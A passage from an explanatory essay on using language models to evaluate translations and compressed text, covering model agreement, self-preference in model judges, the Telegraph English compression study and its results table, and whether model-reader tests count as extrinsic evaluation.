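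Using a different company's model for each job should help, but perhaps less than expected. The 18 models that Säuberli and colleagues tested on exam questions came from four families, and they agreed much more with one another than with people about which questions were hard. Models of similar size were especially alike, even across families. This doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes, because good readers of any kind tend to find the same questions easy.

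Models don't seem to favor their own work consistently. In Säuberli and Clematide's study, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered questions written by people, by itself and by the other model. When GPT-4 answered, the human-written questions scored highest on text informativity (0.267) and its own came second (0.227). When Llama 2 answered, its own questions scored lowest. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), models summarized well-known books from memory and rated one another's summaries, and only Gemini 2.0 rated its own higher than the others'.

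Favoritism and shared misunderstanding are different problems, because a model could rate its own translations harshly and still miss an idiom it had mistranslated. To measure shared misunderstanding, an evaluator would need a set of translation errors identified by people. The evaluator would then compare how many of those errors a test catches when the translating model also writes and answers the questions with how many it catches when other models do.

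### Text written for a model

Sometimes a model is the intended reader. Companies pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) they send to a language model, so they have a reason to shorten documents first. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite text in a dense notation with one fact per line and about 40 symbols for relations such as cause and contrast. Most people would find the result unpleasant to read, but that doesn't matter here because the evaluator wants to measure a model's ability to recover meaning from it.

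The researchers divided 339 long documents into 4,081 segments of up to 1,000 words. For each segment, GPT-4.1 wrote a question about a main fact, with a reworded correct answer and three wrong ones. A second set of 801 questions covered fine details, with wrong options such as 4.3% where the text has 4.8%. Several models answered the questions from the original segment and from a compressed version. For comparison, the researchers tested LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting the tokens it predicts to be least important.

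| Questions | Model reader | Original | Telegraph English | LLMLingua-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main facts | GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 99.1% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 98.0% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Fine details | GPT-4o | 99.6% | 96.5% | 93.3% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 93.8% | 84.3% | 82.0% |

Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that their notation, Telegraph English, is better than deletion at the same compression. But Telegraph English kept 58.5% of the tokens on average, while LLMLingua-2 was set to keep 50%, so some of its lead may come from the extra text. On main facts, two of the three leads are only 0.1 points, or about four questions. The lead on fine details is more convincing, particularly with GPT-4o.

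The questions detected real losses. The notation shortened a legal deadline of "30 calendar days" to "30D", so a question about whether the deadline was in calendar or business days could no longer be answered. This was one of 187 main-fact questions that GPT-4.1-nano answered correctly from the original but not from the compressed text. Its overall score fell by 3 points, or about 122 questions, so it must also have answered roughly 65 questions correctly from the compressed text but not from the original. Some of the changes in both directions are therefore probably due to chance.

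The study did not test how many questions GPT-4.1 could answer without the text, and this baseline matters as much for a model reader as for any other. If GPT-4.1 could guess 60% of the main-fact answers, the compressed text lost about 2% of what the original conveyed, rather than the 0.9% in the raw scores. Guessing is less of a problem for fine details, since nobody can work out from general knowledge whether a figure was 4.8% or 4.3%.

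OpenAI models also compressed the text, wrote the questions and answered them. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that human-written questions or a wider range of question writers would be better. A company that uses another firm's models would need to repeat the test with those models.

### Is a test without human readers extrinsic?

Fernandes and colleagues call TREQA an extrinsic evaluation because it judges a translation by how well a reader can use the information in it, unlike metrics that predict a quality score.

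The opposing view is that the model reader is part of the measuring instrument. Its answers serve only to calculate the score, so the test compares the information in two texts, much as SUMMAC's question-answering task did. Kamoi and colleagues' analysis supports this view. They argue that a long question contains nearly everything in the sentence it came from, so answering it from the source is close to checking entailment, which is an intrinsic evaluation.

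Which of these views is right depends on the text's intended audience. Translated novels are written for people, so a model's answers about one are extrinsic evidence only if they predict how people would do. The studies above give limited support for that when the text is difficult. Telegraph English is written for models, so testing it on models is extrinsic in the ordinary sense. But those models will mostly be used for other work, such as long tasks with several steps, and a four-option question is only a rough substitute for that.
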